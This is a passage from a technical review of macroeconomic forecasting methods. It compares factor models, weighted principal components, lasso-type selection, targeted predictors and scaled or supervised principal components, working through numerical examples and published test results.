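as the panel and the sample grow. Bai and Ng (2021), in *Approximate Factor Models with Weaker Loadings*, proved that principal components still converge on the true factors under this condition, though more slowly than when the factors are pervasive. They let λ grow like N^α, where α = 1 is the pervasive case. With α = 0.5, a panel of 400 series has a λ of the order of 20.

An example shows how the damage builds up. Suppose that ten series respond to a factor of variance 1 with a loading of 0.5, so λ is 2.5, and that every series in the panel has independent noise of variance 1. The forecaster has 240 months of data. For large panels of this kind, random-matrix theory gives the squared correlation between the first component and the true factor as

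(λ² − N/T)/(λ² + λ),

or zero if N/T exceeds λ².

| Series in the panel, of which ten are relevant | N/(Tλ) | Share of the factor's variance captured |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.02 | 71% |
| 100 | 0.17 | 67% |
| 400 | 0.67 | 52% |
| 800 | 1.33 | 33% |
| 1,500 | 2.50 | 0% |

Ninety useless series do little harm, which is consistent with the mild losses in panels of 100 to 150 series. With 1,490 useless series, the first principal component is unrelated to the factor.

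The condition is stricter for some kinds of noise than for others. Choi and Yuan (2024), in *High Dimensional Factor Analysis with Weak Factors*, proved that principal components remain consistent for any α between 0 and 1 when the dependence in the noise meets certain conditions. But Chao and Swanson constructed a case in which the estimated factor shrinks to zero whatever its true value. They propose testing each series and dropping the irrelevant ones, which makes the factor pervasive in the remaining panel. Kaufmann and Schumacher (2017), in *Identifying relevant and irrelevant variables in sparse factor models*, separate the relevant series from the irrelevant ones within the factor model, using a Bayesian prior under which many loadings can be zero.

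But dropping series cannot add information. In the example, even ideal weights on the ten relevant series capture only λ/(1 + λ), or 71%, of the factor's variance. If λ stays bounded as the forecaster adds series, some error always remains, and no method can recover the factor consistently. Hounyo and Li (2026) say in *Supervised Mixed-Frequency Learning for Macro-Financial Forecasting When Factors are Weak* that this limit also applies to their own method, even though it uses the target to guide the extraction.

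Econometricians disagree about whether missing a weak factor matters. According to *The Dynamic, the Static, and the Weak* (2024), missing one has little practical effect, because a factor escapes detection only when the correlations it creates in the panel are small. But a factor can explain little of the panel and still predict the target well. Hounyo and Li cite the gap between long-term and short-term interest rates, which affects only a few series but is among the most reliable predictors of output growth and recessions. Boivin and Ng's nominal panel included several such interest-rate spreads, which may be why it predicted real variables so well.

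### What better weights can repair

Supporters of large panels can reply that the forecaster should keep every series and weight them properly. The ideal weights would use the full covariance matrix of the errors, as generalized least squares does in a regression. For 147 series, that matrix has 10,878 distinct entries, and its sample estimate cannot be inverted because removing the estimated factors leaves some combinations of the series with no error. Boivin and Ng therefore tried two simpler rules, the weighted principal components in their table.

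One rule weights each series by the inverse of its error variance. This corrects for noisy series, and in the example with 20 good and 20 noisy series it gives the ideal 0.04. In the forecasts, it cut the relative error for real variables from 0.76 to 0.66 but raised it for prices from 0.81 to 0.90. The gain for real variables may again come from the spreads. Six factors explain 75% to 86% of the spreads' variation, so the rule gives each spread four to seven times the weight of a series the factors do not explain.

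This rule does not fix duplication, because each copy of a series gets the same weight as the original. It can also make oversampling worse. In the example with real and nominal factors, the real series have smaller errors and so get larger weights, which raises the ratio of the two eigenvalues from 1.7 to 3.0.

The other rule divides by the average absolute covariance between a series' error and all the errors in the panel, including its own. This corrects for duplication and much of the noise. In the example with eleven identical series, each gets a weight of 1/11, so they count as one series and the error variance returns to 0.10. The rule beat unweighted components for about 65% of the 147 series, but the average gain was small, perhaps because the forecaster has to estimate the covariances. The rule also does not correct the ranking of the factors.

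The Kalman filter in a dynamic factor model handles noise well by giving noisier series less weight. But the usual versions of the model treat errors as independent across series. If the data include eleven copies of one series, the model treats them as eleven independent measurements, which makes its estimate worse while reducing its reported uncertainty.

The large model that Alvarez and colleagues tested was of this type. In their simulations, a single factor drove ten categories of ten series, and the series in each category also shared a shock specific to that category. They compared a model of all 100 series with a model of one typical series per category, over 50 periods. The table gives the mean squared error of the estimated factor.

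| Simulated panel | All 100 series | One series per category |
|---|---|---|
| Series-specific errors independent | 0.12 | 0.20 |
| Errors of neighboring series in a category correlated at 0.9 | 0.19 | 0.20 |
| The same, with 20 series in one category and 5 in two others | 0.32 | 0.19 |

When the series-specific errors were independent, the large panel was clearly better than the small one. Duplication removed nearly all of that advantage, and unequal categories made the large panel much worse, even though the model estimated the noise of each series. When the factor was strongly persistent, the large model forecast worse than the small one in every design. The short sample may explain much of this, because with 150 periods the two models forecast the target about equally well when the series-specific errors were independent.

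Duplication also makes keeping more components a less effective remedy. Alvarez and colleagues used a standard criterion to choose the number of factors in the balanced panel with correlated errors. The panel had only one true factor, but the criterion selected 10.9 on average, just under the maximum of 11, because each category looked like a separate factor. Using all the selected factors improved the estimate of the true factor but raised the squared forecast error for the target from 1.34 to 1.52, since each extra factor needed a coefficient estimated from 50 periods. One alternative is a hierarchical model, which has a factor for each category and a separate one for the whole economy, so that it doesn't treat shocks shared within a category as independent evidence.

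None of these weights corrects for oversampling, because they depend only on the panel. A dynamic factor model that includes GDP does little better, since its factors must fit every series and GDP is one of dozens. Reordering the factors requires information about the target.

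## The case for selecting a few indicators

The most direct way to use information about the target is to regress it on the indicators and keep the few that help. Supporters of selection think most series in a large panel are irrelevant to any one target. A factor model summarizes the panel, and the summary may have little to do with GDP. Cashin and colleagues object that principal components combine every series into one weighted average, which can dilute the most useful ones.

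Different targets may also need different indicators. Jokubaitis, Celov and Leipus (2019), in *Sparse structures with LASSO through Principal Components*, forecast investment, consumption, imports and exports for the United States and four European countries. They chose a separate set of monthly series for each target because investment and trade are much more volatile than GDP, while consumption is usually smoother. In tests covering 2005 to 2019, sparse methods could beat both factor models and models that use only the target's own past values.

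A short list is also easier to check. With ten indicators, an economist can see whether each coefficient has a sensible sign. If the model implies that rising retail sales reduce GDP, something is probably wrong with it.

### How the lasso chooses

A forecaster can't try every subset, because 100 indicators have about 10³⁰ of them. The lasso, which the statistician Robert Tibshirani introduced in 1996, replaces the search with a single calculation. It finds the coefficients that minimize

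(1/2T) Σₜ (yₜ − β₁x₁ₜ − … − β_N x_Nₜ)² + λ(|β₁| + … + |β_N|).

Ridge regression and the lasso both minimize the squared errors in the sample plus a penalty, whose strength is λ. Ridge regression penalizes the squares of the coefficients, which adds almost nothing when a coefficient is tiny, so it keeps every indicator. The lasso penalty rises by λ for each unit of a coefficient's absolute size, even near zero, so the lasso can drop indicators.

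Suppose the indicators are uncorrelated and have variance 1, and let b be the least-squares coefficient of one of them. If b is positive, raising the lasso coefficient β from zero improves the fit at the rate b − β and adds to the penalty at the rate λ. The best β is therefore the one at which b − β equals λ. If b is smaller than λ, the first step already costs more than it gains, and β stays at zero. This is the soft-threshold rule:

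- if b is above λ, the lasso coefficient is b − λ
- if b is between −λ and λ, it is 0
- if b is below −λ, it is b + λ.

With a threshold of 0.15, the lasso changes least-squares coefficients of 0.50, 0.20 and 0.05 to 0.35, 0.05 and 0. This drops the third indicator, but it also shrinks the first coefficient by 0.15, which is a mistake if the true value is 0.50.

Two variants reduce that bias. The relaxed lasso uses the lasso to choose the indicators, then estimates their coefficients again with a smaller penalty or none. The adaptive lasso divides each indicator's penalty by the size of a first estimate of its coefficient, b. With a threshold of 0.03/|b|, the three indicators have thresholds of 0.06, 0.15 and 0.60, and their coefficients become 0.44, 0.05 and 0. Jokubaitis and colleagues warn that with real data a forecaster cannot fully expect the lasso both to choose the right variables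 and to estimate their coefficients consistently.

The forecaster usually sets λ by cross-validation, which repeatedly estimates the model on part of the sample and scores it on the rest, or with a criterion that penalizes each coefficient included. The choice matters because a λ that is too small lets in useless indicators. With 80 quarters of data and noise of variance 1, the least-squares coefficient of a useless indicator has a standard error of 1/√80, or 0.11, so about 18 of 100 useless indicators will have coefficients beyond ±0.15 by chance. To exclude nearly all of them, the threshold has to be about √(2 ln(N)/T) for N candidates and T quarters, which is 0.24 for ten candidates, 0.34 for 100 and 0.42 for 1,000.

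Supporters of selection stress how slowly this threshold rises. Going from 100 candidates to 1,000 raises it by less than a quarter, whereas ten times as many coefficients would ruin a least-squares regression. But adding irrelevant indicators still does harm, because the relevant ones have to clear the higher threshold too. A threshold of 0.34 sets a coefficient of 0.20 to zero and shrinks one of 0.50 to 0.16.

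The slow growth also assumes well-behaved data, but economic series have occasional extreme values, which can make a useless indicator look useful. For such data, *Sparse Tree-Based Aggregation for Time Series Regressions* (Corillon, Smeekes and Wilms, 2026) proves an upper limit on the prediction error that grows with a power of the number of coefficients instead of its logarithm. The power is larger when extreme values are more common.

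### Indicators that resemble each other

In the calculation above, the indicators were uncorrelated, but economic indicators rarely are. Suppose two surveys of manufacturers have a correlation of 0.95, and that in the sample their correlations with GDP growth are 0.50 and 0.48. With λ at 0.15, the lasso gives the first survey a coefficient of 0.35. The second survey's covariance with the errors is then 0.48 − 0.95 × 0.35, or 0.1475, which is just below λ, so its coefficient is zero.

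If the two sample correlations had been reversed, the lasso would have kept the second survey and dropped the first. With 80 quarters, the gap between the correlations has a standard error of about 0.035, so a gap of 0.02 could easily arise by chance, and the choice between the surveys is effectively arbitrary.

The elastic net, which Hui Zou and Trevor Hastie proposed in 2005, adds a ridge penalty to the lasso penalty:

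λ[a Σ|βᵢ| + (1 − a) Σβᵢ²],

where a is between 0 and 1. To see why this helps, take two identical indicators. Coefficients of 0.35 and 0 have the same lasso penalty as 0.175 and 0.175, and the fit is the same as well. But the sum of squares is 0.12 in the first case and 0.06 in the second, so any amount of ridge penalty favors the even split. Strongly correlated indicators therefore tend to enter or leave the model together, which statisticians call the grouping effect.

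The next table applies the three methods to uncorrelated indicators, with penalties chosen so that each method turns 0.50 into 0.35.

| Least-squares coefficient | Lasso | Ridge | Elastic net |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.35 | 0.35 | 0.35 |
| 0.20 | 0.05 | 0.14 | 0.09 |
| 0.05 | 0 | 0.035 | 0 |

With the same settings, the elastic net would keep both surveys, with coefficients of 0.24 and 0.13. It is more stable but selects more indicators.

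The lasso also never needs more than T indicators. Suppose it gave non-zero coefficients to 81 indicators with only 80 quarters of data. Some weighted sum of the 81 indicators would then be zero in every quarter. The forecaster could change the coefficients in proportion to those weights without changing the fit, and could continue until one coefficient reached zero, without raising the penalty. This limit hardly matters for quarterly indicators, because a model with 80 coefficients would predict badly anyway. It matters more when each indicator has many lags. If all 13 weeks of a series help to predict GDP, six such series need 78 coefficients. The elastic net doesn't have this limit.

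### Selecting an indicator together with its lags

Another problem with the plain lasso is that it treats each lag of weekly data as a separate candidate. It might keep the third and eleventh weeks of jobless claims and drop the rest, which is hard to justify economically. Corillon and colleagues show this with the daily volatility of Apple's share price, where the lasso picked a scattered set of days from the previous 20.

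Andrii Babii, Eric Ghysels and Jonas Striaukas addressed this in *Machine learning time series regressions with an application to nowcasting* (2020). They describe the lag weights of each indicator with a few polynomial curves, as in MIDAS regression, and treat the coefficients on those curves as one group. Their sparse-group lasso has the penalty

λ[γ Σ|βᵢ| + (1 − γ) Σ_G ‖β_G‖],

where ‖β_G‖ is the square root of the sum of squared coefficients in group G. The second term works like a soft threshold on the whole group. Take γ = 0, λ = 0.15 and uncorrelated indicators. A group with coefficients of 0.30 and 0.40 has a size of 0.50, which the penalty reduces to 0.35, so the coefficients become 0.21 and 0.28. A group with 0.06 and 0.08 has a size of 0.10, so both become zero and the indicator leaves the model with all its lags. With γ between 0 and 1, the first term can also remove single curves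 from an indicator that stays.

With 30 weekly indicators and four curves each, the forecaster still starts with 120 coefficients. But if the penalty keeps only five indicators, 20 coefficients remain, and the forecaster gets a list of five series rather than scattered weeks.

Babii, Ghysels and Striaukas compared their sparse-group lasso with the New York Fed's factor model on the same data, for quarters from the start of 2002 to mid-2017. Two months before the end of the quarter, the sparse-group lasso was more accurate by a statistically significant margin. At later horizons, when more of the quarter's data were out, the difference was not significant. The sparse-group lasso also beat the lasso without groups. This is good evidence that selection can match a central bank's factor model in ordinary times, although the test period contains one deep recession and stops before the pandemic.

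Selection has a practical advantage when there are many targets. In *Panel Data Nowcasting*, Babii, Ball and colleagues (2023) used the sparse-group lasso to nowcast the price-earnings ratios of a large set of companies. They consider it impractical to build a separate dynamic factor model for each firm. Pooling the firms in one regression also eases the shortage of data, because each firm adds its own quarters to the sample. Their nowcasts had significantly smaller squared errors than those based on the consensus of stock analysts. GDP nowcasters can pool like this only if they assume that different countries or sectors respond to the indicators in the same way.

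### Two recent tests

Cashin and colleagues compared selection with principal components on Chinese data, where the official statistics have a short history and the economy has changed greatly. They started with 166 monthly series and dropped those that began after early 2011, leaving 132. They then reduced this panel in three ways: stepwise selection, the lasso and principal components.

The stepwise procedure adds one indicator at a time and keeps it only if it improves a fit criterion that penalizes extra coefficients, has the sign that economic reasoning suggests, and is statistically significant at the 5% level. The lasso was tested in four versions. One did not check signs, and the other three removed indicators with implausible signs, either all at once or one at a time under stricter or looser rules.

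The lasso with the looser one-by-one rule did best, with an RMSE of 0.01472 over the 13 test quarters, or about 1.5 percentage points of growth. A bridge equation with stepwise selection came close, at 0.01655. Principal components did worst of the three approaches, whether the researchers used them in a bridge equation, a MIDAS regression or a dynamic factor model. But the lasso without sign restrictions also did poorly, and it missed the turning points during and after the worst of the pandemic.

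The lasso's lead over the bridge equation is fragile. Over 13 quarters, the gap between their sums of squared errors is what a single error of 2.7 percentage points would add, so one bad quarter could account for all of it. The researchers also picked the best of their lasso versions using the same 13 quarters on which they compared it with its rivals. Once the pandemic began, they added back to the models any variables that were significant in both the pre-pandemic and the later data, which may have used information that a forecaster in early 2020 lacked.

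Judgment about which sign each indicator should have mattered more than the choice of algorithm, and both leading models used it. With 51 quarters of data and 132 candidates, many indicators will fit the past by chance, and about half of these will have the wrong sign. A sign restriction therefore removes many false discoveries without using up any data. Stepwise selection also worked well when the chosen series went into a dynamic factor model, so the poor results for principal components may come from the panel rather than the use of factors.

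StarTime, the method that Corillon and colleagues propose, uses the data to choose whether a series enters by the day, week, month or quarter. With six monthly lags, for example, it writes each month's coefficient as the sum of three parts: one for that month, one shared by the three months of its quarter and one shared by all six. It then puts a lasso penalty on both the parts and the coefficients. If the penalty removes the monthly parts for one quarter, the three months share one coefficient, and the model in effect uses the quarterly total.

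Corillon and colleagues tested the method on US GDP from 1992 to mid-2025. Their full set had 30 variables (five daily, three weekly, 20 monthly and two quarterly), including the last quarter's GDP growth. With all lags, these give 398 predictors, 300 of them from the five daily series. They also picked a reduced set of two weekly series, eight monthly series and past GDP growth, which gives 49 predictors. They estimated each model on a moving window of 105 quarters. They compared StarTime with a version that re-estimates the chosen coefficients by least squares, and with software for the sparse-group lasso. The table shows the RMSE in percentage points of quarterly growth, calculated from their mean squared errors.

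| Method and number of predictors | Nowcast, all test quarters | Nowcast, outside 2020–2021 | Forecast of the next quarter, all test quarters |
|---|---|---|---|
| StarTime, 49 | 1.55 | 0.39 | 2.00 |
| StarTime, 398 | 2.64 | 0.75 | 2.58 |
| StarTime with re-estimation, 49 | 1.41 | 0.41 | 2.14 |
| StarTime with re-estimation, 398 | 1.82 | 0.66 | 1.85 |
| Sparse-group lasso software, 49 | 1.91 | 0.39 | 1.74 |
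| Sparse-group lasso software, 398 | 2.74 | 0.42 | 1.89 |

All three nowcasts were worse with the full set. Outside the pandemic, both versions of StarTime with 398 predictors were less accurate than an autoregression (RMSE 0.54) that forecast each quarter from the previous one. In the table, only the re-estimated version's forecast of the next quarter improved with the full set.

This result supports using short lists but not the claim that an algorithm can find them. The researchers chose the 49 predictors on economic grounds. When the penalty had to select on its own from all 398 predictors, which included those 49, it did not find a list as good. Outside the pandemic, using the larger set reduced the accuracy of the sparse-group software far less than that of StarTime. The sparse-group software may have been running without its group term, since Corillon and colleagues set the mixing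 weight to one, which leaves only the lasso penalty in the formula above.

The test has other limits. It covered fewer than 30 quarters, eight of them in the pandemic, and the researchers found no single model significantly better than the others. They also ignored publication delays and data revisions, so the nowcasts use figures that a real forecaster would not yet have had.

### Lists that change

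In the same experiment, the selected predictors changed over time. In the nowcasts from the reduced set, the re-estimated version of StarTime always kept industrial production and payroll employment for the first month of the quarter. But it kept industrial production for the other two months in only 35% of the windows, and the previous quarter's GDP growth in 69%. Neighboring windows share 104 of their 105 quarters, so replacing one quarter sometimes added or removed a predictor.

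The selected series also differ between methods. In the Chinese study, the lasso picked series from almost every category except real estate, while stepwise selection picked mainly production and government series and largely ignored prices and financial variables. The two lists led to similar accuracy. Babii and colleagues found that the selected predictors changed a great deal when they nowcast price-earnings ratios from their two components instead of directly. These differences weaken the argument that a short list is easy to interpret, and they fit de Mol and colleagues' warning about reading economic meaning into the lasso's choices.

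Supporters of selection reply first that an unstable list of selected indicators need not mean an unstable nowcast. In the two-survey example, the nowcasts from a model using one survey and a model using the other typically differ by only about 0.11 standard deviations of GDP growth. A forecaster who cares only about accuracy can accept that difference, but one who has to explain last week's revision to a committee may not.

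Another approach is to decide as much as possible before the algorithm runs, either by choosing candidate indicators on economic grounds or by restricting the signs of their coefficients. Corillon and colleagues similarly advise forecasters who know roughly how many lags matter to specify that number rather than give the method a much longer history. These restrictions make the lists of selected indicators more stable and seem to improve accuracy, but they bring back the judgment that automatic selection was meant to replace. Cashin and colleagues note that researchers who rely on judgment can overlook better models and introduce their biases.

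Grouping is a more systematic remedy. The forecaster can put all housing series in one group and all price series in another, then choose mainly among groups, which are less alike than the series within them. Some forecasters go further and use selection only to decide which series should form the factors.

Bayesian methods avoid committing to one list of indicators. *Bayesian Bi-level Sparse Group Regressions for Macroeconomic Density Forecasting* (Mogliani and Simoni, 2024) uses a prior with two levels. It assigns each group of indicators a probability that all its coefficients are exactly zero, and each coefficient in the remaining groups a probability that it is zero. The data then update these probabilities. A simulation draws thousands of sets of coefficients, each with its own list of indicators, and the forecast combines their predictions. If two surveys are nearly identical, some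 draws will include one and some the other, which shows the forecaster that the data are not enough to choose between them. The method also gives a whole distribution for GDP growth instead of a single number.

Mogliani and Simoni tested this on simulated data with 200 periods and 20 groups of predictors. Depending on the simulation, five or ten of the groups contained one relevant predictor each. The comparison methods were a Bayesian sparse-group lasso and a prior that selects whole groups but not single predictors. The table shows the error of the predicted distribution divided by that of an autoregression, so figures below 1 mean that the predictors helped.

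| Candidate predictors | Relevant predictors | Two-level selection | Sparse-group lasso | Whole groups only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 5 | 0.72 | 0.87 | 0.90 |
| 300 | 5 | 0.74 | 1.04 | 1.15 |
| 100 | 10 | 0.93 | 1.00 | 1.14 |
| 300 | 10 | 1.00 | 1.10 | 1.32 |

When five predictors mattered, adding 200 useless ones barely affected the two-level method, but the other two methods became worse than the autoregression. When ten mattered, even the two-level method gained little or nothing. The total signal was as strong as before, but each relevant predictor carried less of it and was harder to distinguish from noise.

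A second set of simulations imitated a quarterly target with 100 monthly indicators, each with 12 lags. In the simulations where lag weights rose and then fell, the two-level method was first run with a separate coefficient for every lag. When five indicators mattered, it found 99% of them, with a relative error of 0.72. When ten mattered, it found 23%, with an error of 0.96. Forcing the weights to follow a restricted curve raised the share of the ten it found to 88% and lowered the error to 0.77. But when all 12 lags had equal weight, the method with the same curve found only 18% of the ten.

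These simulations also favored selection because they used 200 quarters (fifty years) of data and noise with only a fifth of the variance of the signal. A GDP nowcaster with 80 noisier quarters would probably run into the same trouble at a smaller number of relevant indicators, so the case for selection depends heavily on how sparse economic relations are.

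## Choosing indicators with the target in view, then extracting factors

A forecaster can use the lasso only to choose the indicators, then extract common factors from them. Series unrelated to the target no longer shape the factors, and the forecaster does not have to choose between two similar surveys.

### Targeted predictors

Bai and Ng (2006), in *Forecasting Economic Time Series Using Targeted Predictors*, turned this idea into an algorithm. They borrowed it from genetics, where researchers had used it to find small sets of genes linked to a disease. The forecaster takes these steps:

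1. For each indicator in turn, regress the target on a constant, four of its own lags and that one indicator, and note the indicator's t-statistic (its coefficient divided by the standard error).
2. Rank the indicators by the absolute size of their t-statistics.
3. Keep the indicators whose t-statistics pass a threshold.
4. Extract principal components from those indicators.
5. Regress the target on its own lags and the components, using a criterion that penalizes extra coefficients to decide how many to include.
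6. Insert the latest values to get the forecast.

The lags in the first step screen out series that only repeat information in the target's own past. Bai and Ng tried thresholds of 1.28, 1.65 and 2.58. If all 132 series in their panel had been useless, about 26, 13 and 1 of them would have passed by chance.

A small change in the data can push a series across this "hard" threshold, and because each indicator is tested separately, many near-copies may be selected. Bai and Ng's "soft" version therefore ranks the indicators by least angle regression, a close relative of the lasso. It starts with the series most correlated with the target and raises that coefficient until a second series is equally correlated with what remains unexplained. It then moves both coefficients together until a third series is equally correlated, and so on. A near-copy of a series already in the model explains little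 of what remains, so it enters late. Bai and Ng added an elastic net penalty and extracted factors from the first 30 series to enter, because in their experience principal components need about that many.

They tested both versions on US consumer price inflation from 1970 to 2003, reselecting the indicators each month from the data up to that point. The table gives squared errors relative to those of an autoregression.

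| Series used | 1 month ahead | 6 months | 12 months | 24 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factors from all 132 | 0.973 | 0.653 | 0.597 | 0.492 |
| Factors from those with a t-statistic above 1.65 | 0.928 | 0.666 | 0.646 | 0.535 |
| Factors from the first 30 by least angle regression | 0.950 | 0.626 | 0.587 | 0.470 |
| The same, with squares of the series as extra candidates | 0.936 | 0.597 | 0.531 | 0.602 |
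| Least angle regression's own short list, without factors | 0.970 | 0.722 | 0.751 | 0.675 |

The soft version beat the full panel at every horizon, but only by 2% to 4%. The hard version beat the full panel one month ahead but was 2% to 9% worse further out. Adding squares, which lets the factors respond to unusually large movements, produced the biggest gains at six and twelve months but a large loss at 24. The clearest result, in the last row, is that a few selected series did much worse from six months on than 30 series condensed into factors, so information beyond the best few was still useful.

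The chosen set changed with the horizon. One month ahead, about 10% of the series passed the 1.65 threshold in more than four-fifths of the months, and interest rates ranked highest. Twelve months ahead, the share was 41%. Measures of the money supply, housing starts and employment ranked highest, and interest rates fell below fiftieth. The set also grew over time. For one-month forecasts, an average of 32 series passed in the 1970s, 62 in the 1980s and 74 in the 1990s. Some of that rise is probably due to the sample, which grew every month. A series with a correlation of 0.1 with the target has a t-statistic of about 1.1 after 120 months and 2.0 after 400. Bai and Ng see the changes as an advantage of targeting, since a factor model that always uses the same 132 series can't adapt when relationships shift.

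In year-ahead forecasts of other targets, factors from the 30 series gave a lower squared error than factors from the full panel for personal income (by 9%), industrial production (7%) and employment (about 12%), but a 5% higher one for retail sales. For income and retail sales, entering the top five series directly worked better than using factors from either panel.

Fosten (2016), in *Revisiting Targeted Factors*, found a larger benefit. He forecast six US series a year ahead, from 1984 to 2009. Factors from the full panel of 144 series did worse than an autoregression for all six, by 1% to 16%. Boivin and Ng's weights, which correct for noise and duplication but ignore the target, did no better. With Bai and Ng's 30 series, the squared error was 16% below the autoregression's for consumer prices and 23% below for employment, and it was higher only for the S&P 500. Fosten then combined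 the two ideas, giving more weight to selected series that predicted the target well and whose errors overlapped little with those of other series. One version beat the autoregression for all six targets, by 9% to 19%, although Bai and Ng's rule was still better for consumer prices and employment. Fosten also lists earlier tests in which targeting helped with GDP growth in Germany and New Zealand but not in the Netherlands.

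### Selecting by the factor model's own weights

A factor forecast is a weighted sum of the indicators, though the forecaster never estimates those weights directly. If V holds the weights that turn the indicators x into components, and β the coefficients on the components, the forecast is β′V′x, so the indicators' weights are Vβ. Rünstler (2016), in *On the design of data sets for forecasting with dynamic factor models*, proposed using these weights to select indicators. The forecaster starts with the whole panel, removes the series with the smallest weight, estimates the model again and repeats, then chooses the list with the smallest forecast error in an early part of the sample. In a dynamic factor model, the weights come from the Kalman filter and are summed over an indicator's current and past values, so they also reflect publication delays.

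This rule treats similar series differently than least angle regression does. If two manufacturing surveys follow the same factor, they get similar prediction weights, so the rule keeps both. Rünstler considers this better for estimating a factor, because each survey is another measurement of it. But it conflicts with the advice to avoid near-copies. His simulations could not show the harm from keeping them, because he gave every pair of series the same error correlation.

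He tested the method on GDP growth in the euro area, Germany and France, with about 70 monthly series for each. He selected the series using data up to 2000 and scored the forecasts on 2001 to 2007 and on 2010 to mid-2014. For the euro area, choosing 10 to 15 series by prediction weights lowered the RMSE of the nowcasts by about 15% compared with the full panel. In Germany, the gain was less than 10% before the financial crisis and disappeared afterwards. In France, selecting 40 to 60 series gave small gains in both periods. Selection hardly improved forecasts of the next quarter anywhere. After the crisis, a simple autoregression beat the factor model in the euro area and France, even with selected series.

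### Scaling each series by its predictive slope

Selection is a crude kind of weighting, since each series counts fully or not at all. *Scaled PCA* (Huang, Jiang and colleagues, 2022) keeps the whole panel but multiplies each series by its predictive slope, the coefficient from a regression of the target on that series alone, before extracting principal components. Principal components give more weight to series with higher variance, so this scaling gives series with larger slopes more influence on the factors.

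Suppose there are five indicators, each with variance 1. Four are manufacturing surveys with correlations of 0.8 with one another, and the fifth is the gap between long-term and short-term interest rates, which is uncorrelated with the surveys. GDP growth, also with variance 1, has a correlation of 0.1 with each survey and 0.5 with the interest-rate gap. The first ordinary principal component has a variance of 1 + 3 × 0.8 = 3.4. It weights the surveys equally and gives the interest-rate gap, the best predictor, a weight of zero, so its correlation with GDP growth is only 0.11.

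Scaling multiplies the surveys by 0.1 and the gap by 0.5. The survey component's variance becomes 0.1² × 3.4 = 0.034 and the gap's becomes 0.5² = 0.25, so the first component is now the gap alone, and its correlation with GDP growth is 0.5. Without scaling, keeping a second component would also have captured the gap here, but in a real panel several other components might come before it.

Scaling can fail if there are enough surveys. With 50 of them, their common component has a variance of 40.2 before scaling and 0.40 after it, which is again larger than 0.25. This happens with more than 31 surveys. A series with no true link to GDP gets a slope of about 0.1 by chance in 80 quarters, so 50 such surveys could cause the same failure.

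Useless series with independent noise do much less harm. Their slopes are of order 1/√T, so scaling divides their noise variance by about T. Hounyo and Li proved that scaled components can still miss a weak factor unless N/(N₀T²) approaches zero, where N₀ of the N series are relevant. This ratio is 0.0005 for 1,555 series, 100 of them relevant, over 180 months. In panels of this size, the main risk is large blocks of series that move together for reasons unrelated to the target.

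### Selecting, extracting and repeating

In *Prediction When Factors are Weak*, Giglio, Xiu and Zhang extract factors one at a time, using a method called supervised principal components. The method selects the series most correlated with the target, extracts one factor from them, and subtracts the part that factor explains from the target and from every series. It repeats these steps on what is left until no series is correlated enough with the target. Each round can select a different subset, so a factor that moves only a few series can still be extracted once the stronger ones are removed.

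In the example with 50 surveys, suppose each round keeps ten series. The first round selects the interest-rate gap and nine surveys. The surveys still dominate these ten, with a component variance of 7.4 compared with 1 for the gap, so the first factor follows them. After the forecaster subtracts that factor, little variation remains in the surveys, and the second factor is the gap. The method selects the right series, but the forecaster has to estimate a coefficient on the wrong factor first.

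Hounyo and Li's remedy is to scale the series before selecting them. The table compares the four methods in the example.

| Method | Variance of the surveys' component | Variance of the interest-rate gap | First factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary principal components | 40.2 | 1 | surveys |
| Scaling only | 0.40 | 0.25 | surveys |
| Selecting ten series | 7.4 | 1 | surveys |
| Scaling, then selecting ten | 0.07 | 0.25 | interest-rate gap |

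Their method, SsPCA-MIDAS, applies this double supervision to a quarterly target and monthly indicators. It scales each indicator by the slope from a MIDAS regression of the target on that indicator's recent months. The select, extract and subtract rounds then produce monthly factors, and a final MIDAS regression links these to the target, using an exponential Almon curve for the lag weights. Cross-validation sets the number of factors and the number of series in each subset. A related method, *Supervised Dynamic PCA* (2023), scales the indicators together with their lags. It did slightly better than ordinary components that also used lags in simulations where only 10 to 40 of several hundred series responded to the factors, but that comparison used in-sample errors.

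Hounyo and Li simulated panels with two factors that could matter for the target and a strong third factor that did not. The next table shows how much each method's squared error in one-quarter-ahead forecasts exceeded that of a forecaster who knows the true factors.

| Simulated panel | Quarters of data | Ordinary | Scaled | Supervised | Scaled and supervised |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 series, two strong relevant factors | 30 | 43% | 35% | 14% | 12% |
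| 2,000 series, one strong and one weak relevant factor | 30 | 39% | 27% | 20% | 14% |
| 2,000 series, only the weak factor relevant | 30 | 31% | 18% | 12% | 3% |
| The same | 60 | 22% | 15% | 15% | 10% |

The combined method was best in every row, but the last two rows are odd. Doubling the data should bring a method closer to the ideal, as it did for ordinary and scaled components. Both methods that select series instead moved further from the ideal, and their errors also rose in absolute terms. This could happen if some of the selection or tuning used the test quarters, so the simulation may overstate the gains from selection.

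For the empirical test, Hounyo and Li used 1,555 monthly series, of which 126 are US economic and financial series and the rest are returns on groups of stocks in the United States and ten other countries or regions. They predicted eight quarterly US targets from late 2011 to the end of 2024, estimating each model on the latest 60 quarters. The table gives squared errors for GDP growth relative to an autoregression, except in the last column, where the combined method's errors are averaged over GDP growth, inflation, industrial production and unemployment.

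| Quarters ahead | Ordinary, GDP | Supervised, GDP | Scaled, GDP | Scaled and supervised, GDP | Scaled and supervised, four-target average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (the nowcast) | 0.987 | 0.954 | 0.792 | 0.830 | 0.799 |
| 2 | 0.993 | 0.948 | 0.808 | 0.824 | 0.741 |
| 4 | 0.965 | 0.868 | 0.763 | 0.623 | 0.676 |
| 8 | 1.016 | 0.970 | 0.815 | 0.742 | 0.708 |

Ordinary components hardly improved on the autoregression, as one would expect in a panel of mostly stock returns. The combined method reduced the average squared error by 20% for the nowcast and by 26% to 32% at longer horizons. However, scaling alone was slightly better for nowcasts of GDP, industrial production and unemployment. Hounyo and Li attribute this to scarce short-run signal, which makes it harder to choose the subset size.

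These figures probably overstate what a forecaster could achieve in real time. Hounyo and Li used revised data, and the test period includes 2020. The method also cut the squared error of four-quarter-ahead S&P 500 forecasts by 48%. Traders could make large profits from predictability on that scale, so this result is a reason to be wary of the other columns as well.

The selected series were at least plausible. Interest rates and credit spreads ranked near the top for most targets. After March 2020, the selection shifted toward measures of real activity and supply, and toward Asian economies with close trade and technology links to the United States.

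### A three-step method for world trade

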